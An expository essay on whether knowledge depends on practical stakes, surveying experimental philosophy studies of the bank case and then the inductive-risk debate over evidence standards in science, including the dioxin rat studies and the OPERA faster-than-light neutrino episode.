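The argument for subject-sensitive invariantism rests on how knowledge relates to rational action, not on what Hannah would say. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* quotes Bob Beddor's summary of it. People know many things about the world. Someone who knows a claim can rationally act as if it were true. But whether she can rationally do so depends on the stakes, so whether she knows the claim does too. If Hannah knew that the bank would be open on Saturday, it would be reasonable for her to go home on Friday. It isn't reasonable, so she doesn't know. Wu (2023), in *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?*, finds a forerunner in John Locke, who thought that knowledge need not be free of all doubt as long as it is good enough to act on.

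The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Infallibilists deny that people know as much as the argument assumes, and most classic invariantists, including Brown, deny that knowing a claim always makes it reasonable to act on it.

Stanley calls a claim a serious practical question for someone if she must take it into account in deciding what to do, because the expected value of her options depends on whether it is true. Her actual stakes count, even if she is wrong about them. In his case Ignorant High Stakes, a woman believes that nothing depends on when she deposits her check, but in fact an important bill is coming due. She says that she knows the bank will be open. Stanley thinks that she doesn't know this, and that contextualists get the case wrong because they let the standard for knowledge depend on what the people in the conversation believe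 and intend.

Hudson (2015), in *Defending Standards Contextualism*, replies that Stanley's theory has strange results. Stanley says that whether you have an odd number of hairs is not a serious practical question for someone who doesn't care about your hair. By the same reasoning, a woman who stops caring about her bills might, without learning anything about the bank, come to know that it will be open. Hudson also objects that, if stakes can be hidden, nobody can tell from her evidence alone whether she knows. This objection is weaker, because any fallibilist who thinks knowledge requires truth already accepts that evidence alone can't show this.

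Several critics also object that if what people know is part of their evidence, a rise in the stakes takes evidence away from them, and a bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose a woman knows that the bank will be open and treats it as certain. A bookmaker sells her, for 99 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the bank opens. Then her stakes rise, she no longer counts as knowing, and the probability that the bank will open, given her remaining evidence, is only 90%. She now thinks 90 cents is a fair price and sells the ticket back, losing nine cents whether or not the bank opens. Unlike people who sell at a loss after bad news, she has learned nothing new about the bank.

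### Long odds instead of high stakes

According to Weatherson's *Knowledge* (2024), philosophers widely discussed theories on which knowledge depends on the stakes, but few accepted them until opinion began to shift around 2020. He defends his own version, starting from a puzzle about inquiry, which most naturally begins from what one knows. If knowledge required absolute certainty, nobody could even plan a dinner. But if some fixed lower level of certainty were enough, a cook might barely meet it and so know that a guest has no peanut allergy, yet it would still be reckless to start from that assumption. Weatherson concludes that the certainty required for knowledge varies with the inquiry, depending on how important it is to get the answer right and how hard it would be to find out more.

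Weatherson differs from Stanley in holding that long odds, not high stakes as such, destroy knowledge. He knows what he had for breakfast but would not bet on it at a billion to one. High stakes usually come with long odds, but odds can also be long when little is at stake. Suppose it is 98% probable that the bank is open, a wasted trip would take an hour, and looking up the opening hours takes one minute. Skipping the check saves a minute but wastes 1.2 minutes on average (2% of 60), so it makes sense to check. On Weatherson's view, a person in this position may well not know that the bank is open, although she risks losing only an hour.

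On Weatherson's view, someone can lose knowledge because checking becomes easier. A biologist who relies on an accepted result might stop knowing it when a cheap new test comes on the market, and know it again once she has run the test. Weatherson can rightly say that she should no longer take the result for granted, but it is harder to accept that she has stopped knowing it when her evidence hasn't changed.

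Weatherson also denies that the general idea is new. Philo of Larissa, who led Plato's Academy in the early first century BCE, held that nobody knows anything but that people can reasonably act on persuasive impressions, and he asked for more evidence when more was at stake. Classic invariantists can similarly apply a sliding standard to something other than knowledge, while allowing that people know a good deal.

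### One standard for everyone

Classic invariantists still have to explain why Hannah's remark sounds right. If the fixed standard is moderate, Bill meets it and Hannah's remark is false. Rysiew and Brown answer that Hannah uses a false sentence to convey to Sarah the true and useful point that Bill's evidence is not good enough for them to rely on. Jackson finds this implausible as an account of what Hannah thinks, because Hannah thinks Bill is wrong about whether he knows.

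Other classic invariantists appeal to psychology. Jennifer Nagel points out that people with a lot to lose are slower to make up their minds. In experiments that Jackson describes, people judge whether the dots on a screen are mostly moving left or right, and earn money for each correct answer they give within a fixed time. When the experimenters add a delay after each wrong answer, participants take longer and make fewer mistakes. Knowing something requires believing it, so a person who has not yet made up her mind does not know, even if the standard of evidence is the same whatever the stakes. Nagel explains Hannah's judgment of Bill by egocentric bias, the tendency to attribute one's own worries to other people.

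Jackson adds a reason why people should settle questions more readily when little is at stake. Someone planning a day at the cricket may assume that the match will take place, the trains will run, the rain will hold off and lunch will be good, which leaves her one possible future to evaluate. If she treats all four as merely probable, she has sixteen. Evaluating that many is worth the trouble only when a mistake would be serious.

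Mikkel Gerken proposes a different mechanism, in which people find it hard to judge directly whether someone knows a claim, so they judge something easier, whether it would be reasonable for her to act on it. That does depend on the stakes. On all these accounts, people would talk much as contextualists say they do, but the requirements for knowledge would be the same whatever the stakes.

### Same evidence, higher stakes

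DeRose says the best kind of evidence for contextualism is how ordinary speakers use "know", which makes the theory unusually easy to test. In the most direct test, participants read about a character and say whether the character knows something. The experimenters vary what the character stands to lose and keep the character's evidence fixed. Wesley Buckwalter, and separately Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine, published studies of this kind in 2010 and found no effect of stakes.

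Two years later Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley did find an effect of stakes. Their stories were about a woman allergic to pine nuts whose restaurant meal might contain some. In two of three pairs of stories, participants were less willing to say that she knew if more was at stake. But the difference was less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the answers clustered near the neutral middle.

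Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019), in *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, repeated this experiment with about sixty people in each group. They also found a small effect, but only in the pair of stories where Sripada and Stanley had found none. They found no effect in the two pairs where the earlier one had appeared. In one of those two pairs, as in Stanley's Ignorant High Stakes case, the woman did not know what she stood to lose. In the pair that showed an effect, participants also rated the woman's evidence as weaker when the stakes were high, although the evidence was the same. A classic invariantist would expect this if stakes affect how people judge the evidence rather than how strong they require it to be.

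Francis and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 97 people read six stories, each at four levels of stakes. In one story, a researcher called Elaine follows a checklist to make a vaccine. A mistake would give one volunteer mild cold symptoms at the lowest level and kill a hundred volunteers after days of extreme pain at the highest. Participants were equally willing at every level to say that Elaine knew she was making the vaccine correctly, and the same was true of the other five stories.

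In the largest study of this type, *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), Rose, Machery and colleagues gave the bank case to 4,504 people at nineteen sites in sixteen countries, in fourteen languages. Half read that depositing the money was not especially important, and the other half read that an important check would bounce without the deposit. In both versions Bob says he knows that the bank will be open, and he is right. About a fifth of participants could not say whether the deposit was important, and the analysis left them out. Among the other 3,530, Rose and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two groups at only three sites, in Spain, Britain and Japan, and it was small at all three.

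They also asked whether Bob really knew or only thought he did, to allow for the protagonist projection that Buckwalter had studied. When little was at stake, 63% said that he knew, and when a lot was, 58% did. In a sample this size, a five-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is far smaller than the change from "he knows" to "he doesn't" that philosophers had expected.

Small effects of this kind have made it hard to count how many studies found an effect of stakes. Francis and colleagues list a 2010 study by Joshua May and colleagues as having found one, while Rose and colleagues list it as having found none.

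### How many times should Peter proofread?

In a 2012 study, Ángel Pinillos asked participants how much evidence a character needs in order to know something, rather than fixing the evidence and asking whether the character knows. Participants read about Peter, a student who has written a paper for an English class, and said how many times he has to proofread it before he knows that it contains no typos. The median answer was two when typos did not matter much and five when they mattered a great deal.

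This result has been much easier to reproduce. Francis and colleagues put the question to 109 people, using the same six stories in which they had found no effect before. The number of checks that participants required rose with the stakes. In the two stories where lives were at risk, it levelled off once a mistake would kill more than a handful of people. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) asked both kinds of question in 17 populations in 11 countries, including previously untested indigenous groups. Across cultures, they found a stakes effect when they asked how much evidence a character needs, but none when they fixed the evidence.

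Buckwalter and Schaffer doubt that the effect has anything to do with knowledge. When they replaced "knows" in Pinillos's question with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", participants gave the same pattern of answers, even though nobody needs to proofread a paper before hoping that it has no typos. They conclude that participants were responding to the words "has to", since what a person has to do depends on the stakes. Jackson replies that the questions about guessing and hoping are so silly that participants probably read them as questions about knowing.

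Francis and colleagues tested the objection indirectly. They asked some participants how many times Elaine *can* consult her checklist and still not know that she is making the vaccine correctly. This question was not about what Elaine has to do, but the answers still rose with the stakes. Participants could also answer "never", meaning that no number of checks would give Elaine knowledge. In one of three experiments, more participants did so when the stakes were higher, but the other two showed no clear effect. Buckwalter and Schaffer's explanation therefore looks incomplete, though the evidence against it is thin. Gerken's explanation is harder to dismiss, because participants who are wondering when Elaine could safely go ahead would also give higher numbers when the stakes are higher.

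The evidence fits Nagel's explanation a little less well. In one version of his study, Pinillos told participants that Peter already believed his paper had no typos, and the stakes still affected their answers. The effect therefore can't be due only to Peter not having made up his mind, though participants may have imagined him as less confident.

### Taking it back

Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou thought a better test would make the participants the speakers. In *Much at stake in knowledge* (2021), they asked whether people take back a claim to know when the stakes rise. Participants imagined telling a colleague that they knew the bank would be open on Saturday and then receiving a phone call. Some heard nothing relevant, some learned that the deposit was extremely important, and others heard evidence that the bank might be closed. In the first group, 9.8% said they no longer stood by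 their claim, compared with 48% in the second and 96.1% in the third. In a similar story about typos, the figures were 5.9%, 24% and 58%.

Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated the bank experiment and added a version in which the colleague, Peter, is the one who remembers the bank being open. The participant says that Peter knows, and then takes the phone call. Shurakov recruited 922 people, excluded 225 who failed a memory check, and analysed 100 answers for each of the six versions. These are the percentages who withdrew the claim:

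| What the caller says | "I know" | "Peter knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (the caller asks for plants watered and dinner cooked) | 7 | 11 |
| A very important bill is coming due | 53 | 61 |
| Another branch has stopped opening on Saturdays | 95 | 94 |

One weakness of this design is that participants never chose to make the claim they were taking back. Some may have thought from the start that a single visit three weeks ago was not enough for knowledge. In a second experiment with 450 people, Shurakov let them choose between "I know" and "I don't know" before the phone call, and excluded the 53 who chose "I don't know". Of the rest, 6% withdrew their claim when nothing relevant happened, 43% when the stakes rose and 95% when they received contrary evidence. The effect of raising the stakes is much larger than any in the studies that fixed the evidence, although more than half of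 the participants still stood by their claim.

Declining to stand by a claim is weaker than saying it was false. Someone who has just heard about an urgent bill may say "I don't" because she no longer wants anyone to rely on her word. That would fit Rysiew's and Brown's views, though Dinges and Zakkou argue that their results count against explanations of this kind. They also tested whether the effect arises because high stakes make people think of more ways to be wrong, and found that this explains only part of it.

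### Whose stakes were they?

These experiments differ in whose stakes they raised, and the theories disagree about whose stakes count. In the vaccine story, Elaine has a lot to lose, while the participant, who says "Elaine knows", has nothing to lose. Subject-sensitive invariantists should expect a large effect there, but Francis and colleagues found none. Contextualists need not expect one, since they hold that the standard depends on the speaker, though DeRose allows that speakers sometimes adopt the subject's standard.

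In Shurakov's story about Peter, the stakes rise only for the participant. Peter's own stakes and memories stay the same, so on Stanley's theory he should still know. Yet 61% of participants withdrew the claim that he knew, compared with 11% when nothing relevant had happened. These results count against the idea that the subject's stakes are what matters. An earlier experiment by Jumbly Grindrod, James Andow and Nat Hansen kept the evidence fixed and varied the speaker's situation, and its results also favoured contextualism overall.

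The story about Peter is less decisive than it looks, because anyone who says that Peter knows the bank will be open is committed to its being open. A participant who hears about the bill may no longer be willing to assume that. She then has to withdraw "Peter knows" as well, whatever she thinks of Peter's evidence. Hawthorne's related explanation is that people project their own lack of knowledge onto others. DeRose answers with a speaker who has excellent evidence of her own, perhaps because her partner works at the bank. She might still judge that Peter doesn't know once the matter becomes important, even though she has no ignorance to project. Shurakov notes that whether people would judge this way is an open empirical question.

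The answers to Rose and colleagues' first question are a problem for contextualists. Participants judged whether Bob's own statement was true, so Bob's situation should have set the standard. Bob had a lot to lose, but this hardly affected their answers. Relativists can accept this result, since the participants were assessing Bob's statement and had nothing at stake themselves. Relativism also fits the withdrawals well, because someone who takes back an earlier claim seems to be treating it as wrong. Contextualists have to say that the claim was true when the speaker made it, or that the whole story forms a single conversation with one high standard. Markus Kneer has tested the two theories on words such as "tasty", and the way people retract those claims fits contextualism better than MacFarlane's relativism. Nobody had run such a test on "know" when Shurakov wrote.

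Classic invariantists have the most trouble with the withdrawals. Shurakov goes too far, though, in saying that on their theory as many people should withdraw when the stakes rise as when nothing relevant happens. If Nagel is right, high stakes unsettle people's beliefs, and people who are no longer sure should stop saying that they know. But a classic invariantist who relies on such explanations must still explain the jump from 7% to 53%, and why Bob's high stakes made almost no difference to anyone.

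### Why the questions get different answers

Sripada, Stanley and Pinillos suspect that it is hard to keep the evidence the same when the stakes change. When a character with a lot to lose says that he knows something, readers may assume that he has checked carefully. They would then credit him with better evidence just when the higher stakes should make them demand more, and the two effects could cancel out. Francis and colleagues also suggest that the evidence in most stories may be so good that nearly everyone says the character knows, which leaves little room for the stakes to have a visible effect.

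Porter and colleagues think the two kinds of question measure different things. When people are asked how much evidence a character needs, they report their beliefs about when it is appropriate to say that someone knows. When the evidence is fixed, they say whether someone knows. People seem to believe that the standard should rise with the stakes but do not apply this belief to particular cases. But the people who withdrew their claims in Shurakov's experiments were judging a particular case, and about half of them responded to the stakes. So the gap between stated standards and practice cannot be the whole explanation.

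Jackson thinks survey participants respond little to the stakes because they are only reading stories. People judge differently when a situation is psychologically close to them, meaning that it is real, happening here and now, and involves them or their friends. Hannah's check is urgent to her, and her friends will adopt her strict standard in order to help her. But a stranger who reads about her in a survey, for a small payment, has no reason to, so he applies an everyday standard whatever she stands to lose. Jackson expects people to respond to the stakes much more in real life. Asking how often a character should check something may bring participants closer to the character's problem by putting them in the position of giving advice. Philosophers, whose reactions started the debate, may imagine such cases more vividly than people filling in a questionnaire. There is some experimental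 support for the idea that vivid imagining matters. People told to form vivid images while reading a story felt more for its characters, and were about three times as likely as ordinary readers to help pick up pens that the experimenter had dropped.

This explanation fits the withdrawal results in one respect, because the bill in those stories belongs to the participant. But the results fit badly with Jackson's claim that fiction is automatically so distant that changing other details of a story should hardly matter, since an imagined phone call about the bill changed the answers of nearly half the participants. Nobody has tested the explanation on people with real money to lose, where its predictions are boldest.

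### What surveys cannot settle

DeRose's contextualism is a theory about the word "know", so the way people use the word bears on it directly. He cannot easily dismiss the answers of thousands of competent speakers, though he can object to the questions. Subject-sensitive invariantism is a theory about knowledge itself, and Rose and colleagues grant that their findings have little bearing on such a theory if it does not try to account for everyday talk. But they point out that many defenders of both views appealed to it. The experiments have weakened this appeal. They do not affect the argument from knowing to acting, because no survey can show whether a person who knows something is always entitled to act on it.

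People may also be wrong about who knows what. Jackson resists this, arguing that when Hannah says Bill doesn't know, she is making the only judgment that is useful to her, and that to call her mistaken is to show contempt for how people live. He therefore favours some form of relativism. But a judgment can be useful without being true. A hiker may be wise to treat every snake as venomous, though most are not. Whether a snake is venomous doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful to believe, and Jackson thinks there is no comparable fact in the case of knowledge. Classic invariantists think there is one, namely how good Bill's evidence is, and the experiments cannot settle that disagreement.

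For scientific facts, the argument about acting matters more than the surveys. Suppose a clinician and a student both learned from the same textbook that humans normally have 46 chromosomes, and the clinician is about to advise a family based on it. If knowing a claim always entitles a person to act on it, and the clinician should look for better evidence first, then the student knows the number but the clinician does not. If knowing does not always entitle a person to act, both know it, and the clinician should still check because an error would harm her patients far more than it would harm the student.

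## Does science ask for more evidence when mistakes cost more?

A clinician who looks for better evidence before advising a family knows who will suffer if she is wrong. The scientists who established the claim usually had no particular patient in mind, so it is less obvious that they should have asked for more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. The American philosopher Richard Rudner thought that scientists have to consider how serious a mistake would be when they decide how much evidence is enough.

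Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, a step he thought no scientist can skip. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be morally. He set aside the more familiar arguments that science depends on values because scientists choose which problems to study and bring their biases into the laboratory. A defender of value-free science can reply that the choice of a problem comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of it.

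Rudner compared two hypotheses from factory inspection. If the hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, we would want to be very sure, because a mistake could kill people. If it is that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects, we would settle for less certainty. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project physicists had needed it to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

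Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, as Henschen does in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*. Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965 for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

### The threshold

Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from the rule that a rational person chooses the action with the best expected result. Jeffrey (1956) sets out this rule in detail in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Let *p* be the probability that the drug is safe. If the manufacturer accepts that the drug is safe and is wrong, the loss is *A*. If the manufacturer withholds acceptance and the drug is safe, the loss is *W*, from going without a useful drug. Correct decisions cause no loss.

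Accepting does harm only if the drug is unsafe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. Withholding does harm only if the drug is safe, so its expected cost is *p* × *W*. Accepting is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *W*, which rearranges to

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *W*).

If wrongly accepting the drug would do 99 units of harm and wrongly withholding it would do 1, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If shipping a bad batch of buckles would do as much harm as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 0.5.

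The threshold for evidence depends only on the ratio between the harm of wrongly accepting a hypothesis and the harm of wrongly withholding acceptance. If both harms become a thousand times greater, the threshold stays the same, so a decision can become far more important without requiring more evidence. In an epidemic, wrongly withholding a drug may kill more people than wrongly approving it, which would lower the threshold. Rudner's claim that we need to be surer when a mistake would be more serious holds for wrongly accepting a hypothesis, as long as the harm of waiting does not rise too.

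A threshold of 0.5 also seems far too low for a fact, since nobody would call a claim established because it was slightly more likely than not. Jeffrey takes an example from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates urges people to inquire even though he cannot be sure that inquiry ever leads to knowledge. Jeffrey supposes that knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort that a failed inquiry would waste. It is then rational to inquire even if the chance of success is only one in a thousand, but it would be absurd to believe, at those odds, that the inquiry will succeed. Jeffrey says that "faith" in such cases means commitment to a line of action, not intellectual acceptance. The formula gives the conditions for acting as if a hypothesis were true, and it applies to scientific acceptance only if accepting a hypothesis is a kind of action.

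### Let the scientist report a probability

Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample give a probability of 0.995 that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician who wants to give the vaccine to children requires a probability of 0.9999, while a veterinarian who wants to give it to pet monkeys requires only 0.99. The veterinarian might reasonably use the batch and the physician might reasonably refuse it, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give one of them the wrong answer. Jeffrey argued that applying the strictest standard to everybody does not help, because it is too strict for everyone with less to lose. The difficulty is worse for a law of physics, since people will use it in countless decisions where the consequences of error differ. He concluded that the scientist should report the probability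 and let the physician and the veterinarian decide.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.995 is accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.995, so she faces the same question about whether her evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

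Rudner's objection does not show that having a degree of confidence always requires first accepting a claim. Someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without first concluding anything about how confident she is. But a scientist who publishes a probability has to judge that her method of calculating it is sound enough for other people to use. That judgment can be wrong, and other people may be harmed as a result.

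Jeffrey also conceded that his account did not look much like science. Books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probabilities attached. In biology, likewise, Marthe Gautier's group took the number 46 for granted. Scientists accept claims partly because they would soon be unable to work if they had to carry a probability for every earlier result through every new one.

Scientists who advise governments have a further problem, because they cannot always choose the form of their answer. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics have found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for these scientists, partly by generalizing his assumption about how they must communicate their results. For example, an author using the climate panel's fixed terms who cannot decide whether a probability is slightly above or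 below 90% must still choose between "likely" and "very likely", and the wrong choice will overstate or understate the finding.

### Reading the same slides three times

Even a scientist who only reports probabilities has to make many choices to arrive at them. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that inductive risk arises when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer.

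In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin for two years, with about 50 females at each dose. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists had to decide which slides of the rats' livers showed tumours. Robert Squire re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations of the same slides gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists could not agree among themselves and decided by majority vote.

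A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, which may lead to lax rules. Calling every borderline slide malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is and may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, because any bias would affect treated and untreated rats alike. But here the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them. After the 1990 evaluation, the state of Maine relaxed its regulation.

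Interpreting the study involved a similar risk. At the lowest dose, the rats did not have significantly more tumours than untreated ones, which might mean there is a safe dose. But 50 rats are too few to show a small effect. If the dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would be about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of no extra cases in a group of 50. In a human population of a million, the same 1% would be 10,000 people. Countries that assumed a safe dose permitted dioxin levels about a hundred times higher than countries that did not.

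Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With the number of animals fixed, scientists can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If they require a bigger difference before calling it an effect, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers.

Douglas uses these cases to argue, against Jeffrey, that regulators cannot weigh the risk in a pathologist's borderline judgments if they see only the final count. Pathologists should address this by reporting how many slides were borderline and giving the totals both ways, rather than quietly leaning in one direction. But this doesn't scale well, since a study with ten such choices, each with two reasonable options, would have 1,024 versions of its results.

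Douglas limits the argument so that it does not license wishful thinking. Scientists gain little by considering the consequences of an error when its chance is negligible. In some research, such as work on the properties of beams of atoms, it is hard to see how a mistake could hurt anyone. And, as Hempel insisted, wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. Values help the pathologist decide which mistake to risk when a slide is unclear, but they do not affect whether the rat had a tumour.

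### Five sigma

Particle physicists do not normally call a result a discovery until it reaches "five sigma". Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies by chance. When physicists look for a new particle, they estimate how many events known processes would produce, called the background, and check whether they observe more. At five sigma, the background alone would have about one chance in 3.5 million of fluctuating upwards at least that far. Toxicologists in the dioxin studies used a 5% level, or one chance in twenty.

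The harm done by false claims cannot explain this contrast by itself, since false claims about new particles rarely hurt anybody. Weighing that harm against the harm of missing a real effect explains part of it. A toxicologist who demands too much evidence may leave people exposed to a poison, while a physicist who does so merely has to wait. But custom and practicality matter too. A study of fifty rats could not produce five-sigma evidence of a small effect, however much was at stake. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook as saying there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, and Douglas says that most researchers take theirs from tradition or from their software.

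According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), the five-sigma rule began as crude protection against the many chances of a false alarm when physicists don't know in advance where to look. If a physicist checks a thousand independent places for an excess of events, she has about a 74% chance of finding a three-sigma excess in at least one of them, even if nothing is there. For a five-sigma excess, the chance is about one in 3,500.

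Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, lists further arguments for the rule. Past effects of three or four sigma have often disappeared when more data came in. Physicists also find it hard to estimate systematic errors, which come from the equipment or the analysis and do not average out. If those errors dominate and the physicists have underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma result, and a fluctuation of that size is about twenty thousand times more likely. But Lyons thinks these considerations vary too much from one experiment to another for a single bar to make sense. He suggests a graded set, meant to start a discussion:

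| Claim | Surprise | Impact | Places to look | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly, as theory predicts | None | Low | One | 3 |
| The Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | A range of masses | 5 |
| Gravitational waves | None | High | Enormously many | 7 |
| Supersymmetric particles, partners of the known ones | Yes | Very high | Very many | 7 |
| Neutrinos that travel faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | One | More than 8 |

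Only the "impact" column resembles Rudner's concern with the consequences of error, and Lyons mostly uses it to mean importance to physics. Surprising claims need more evidence for a different reason. Suppose physicists want every established claim to be at least 99% probable. If they already think an effect is as likely as not, the data must favour it by 99 to 1. If they start by giving it one chance in a million, the data must favour it by about 99 million to 1. They need the extra evidence to reach the same level of confidence, and would need it even if a mistake had no consequences.

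A fixed number of sigmas cannot replace that reasoning, because it measures only how badly the background explains the data. In one of Lyons's examples, experimenters expect 1 event from known processes alone and 10 if a new particle exists. They see 10, which is just over five sigma, and that result is more than a million times as likely if the particle exists as if it doesn't. When they run the experiment for ten times as long, the expected numbers become 10 and 100, and they see 31. That is again just over five sigma, but 31 is so far short of 100 that the result is now about a hundred million times as likely if the particle doesn't exist.

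### Neutrinos that arrived too early

Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent neutrinos through 730 kilometres of the Earth's crust to the OPERA detector, in a laboratory beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty of 7.4 combine to about 10.1. The early arrival was six times that, which makes it a six-sigma result.

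The team had been careful. They used more than 16,000 neutrino events and measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and the German national metrology institute checked the link between the clocks at the two ends. A six-sigma result is one that chance alone would very rarely produce if the physicists have described their apparatus correctly. Scientific American's *Particles Found to Travel Faster Than Speed of Light* wrongly explained six sigma as physicists' way of saying that a result "is certainly correct".

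The physicists did not announce a discovery. CERN (2011) called the measurement "at odds with well-established laws of nature", judged it unlikely that Einstein's theory needed changing, and asked for independent measurements. In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, and about twenty neutrinos again arrived early, which ruled out one possible error but not others. In February 2012 they reported a possible fault in the optical fibre connector that carried the time signal to their main clock. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light, and CERN attributed the original result to a faulty part of the fibre-optic timing system.

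A higher bar might not have caught the error, because more data would have reduced the statistical uncertainty but not the systematic one. With enough neutrinos, the significance would have climbed towards 60.7 ÷ 7.4, or about 8.2 sigma, and might have passed even Lyons's suggested bar with the bad connection still in place. Other experiments exposed the error because they kept time independently. Dozens of studies repeated the miscounting of human chromosomes, by contrast, because they shared a method. Physicists also found the neutrino result incredible and looked for the fault at once, whereas biologists had expected to find 48 chromosomes.

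### One standard for everyone, or one for each use

Jeffrey's vaccine example seems to suit contextualists who want to say that "established", like "know", shifts with the speaker's situation. On their view, the veterinarian who said "It is established that this batch is safe" and the physician who denied it would both speak truly, though they had read the same report.

This works well enough for two people considering a batch of vaccine, but people who had no part in producing scientific results also use them. If "established" in a journal meant only "established well enough for the researchers' own purposes", a physician would have to find out what those purposes were before she could rely on a result. Most readers could not find that out, and many results are eventually used for purposes that their discoverers never imagined.

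The contextualist philosopher David Henderson has an account that avoids this. He thinks people use the word "know" largely for gatekeeping, that is, to tell one another which sources a community can rely on. A group with a single practical project can set the standard to suit that project. A scientific discipline's results must serve people with all sorts of projects, so its standard has to be demanding. Stephen John similarly argues that scientists speaking to the public cannot adjust their standards to each listener, so they should keep to a fixed standard, high enough that even listeners with a lot to lose can accept it. On this view, how serious a mistake would be should affect the decision to act, but not what counts as established.

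Jeffrey's objection to the strictest standard still needs an answer, since many useful claims don't meet a high standard. A claim that isn't established may still be true, and ignoring it may be unsafe. A regulator may sensibly restrict a chemical that has only a 30% chance of causing cancer, if an unnecessary restriction would do much less harm than the cancers. She doesn't need to call the danger a fact, and scientists would mislead other people who use their findings if they lowered their standard to help her. The strict standard fails when people treat the lack of an established danger as evidence of safety, as they could with the rats on the lowest dose. A claim that the dose is safe should meet the same high standard, and 50 rats are not enough for that either.

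The case for a single public standard is strongest for the claims that scientists most readily call facts. If a claim has a probability of 0.999999, then under the threshold formula one should act on it unless wrongly accepting it would be about a million times as bad as wrongly withholding it. The physician, the veterinarian and nearly everyone else can therefore rely on it, although their thresholds differ. How bad a mistake would be makes a practical difference mainly when the evidence is good but not overwhelming, as in Douglas's examples.

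Actual science only partly fits this picture, because its standards vary by field. Particle physicists share a high standard of evidence for discoveries, but toxicologists use a much lower one. High public standards also do not favour contextualism over its rivals. Henderson would say that scientists speak in a context where the word "know" has strict requirements. A classic invariantist can say instead that scientists wait for more evidence than knowledge requires because so many people will depend on what they publish.

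### Science as a strict context

In *A Contextualist Solution to the Demarcation Problem*, Sartenaer (2024) tries to use contextualism to explain what scientific knowledge is and to distinguish science from both everyday fact-finding and pseudoscience. He starts from Blome-Tillmann's version of contextualism, in which people must rule out the errors that their shared presuppositions leave open. Scientists take very little for granted, so they have to rule out a great deal. In a forerunner of this view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Annis argued in 1978 that a belief is justified only if the believer can meet the objections of the right people, such as a medical student's examiners.

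Sartenaer uses the time of day as an example. Hannah asks a friend for the time, and the friend looks at her watch and says 10:15. By everyday standards, Hannah then knows that it is 10:15 without considering whether her friend is lying. A juror in a murder trial who wants to know whether a shot was fired at 10:15 must consider whether the witness is lying, and needs camera recordings to rule that out. A physicist who helps maintain the world's official time must also rule out tiny errors in individual clocks, and combines readings from atomic clocks in more than eighty laboratories.

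In the example, the physicist's standard is strict because she takes more possible errors seriously, including ones that would never occur to the other two. The harm a mistake would do plays no role. This account fits what happened after the neutrino result better than Rudner's would, since physicists were worried about hidden faults in the timing system, not about harm. It also plausibly explains pseudoscience. Someone who defends a flat Earth and claims the idea is scientific takes on the scientists' list of possible errors, then ignores the ones she cannot rule out.

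However, contexts are harder to rank by strictness than Sartenaer suggests. Jurors routinely consider whether a witness is lying, while scientists usually presume that their colleagues have not invented their data. Each group takes seriously some errors that the other ignores, so it isn't clear that science is always stricter. Sartenaer could reply that science is stricter about most kinds of error, which is probably true but hard to measure.

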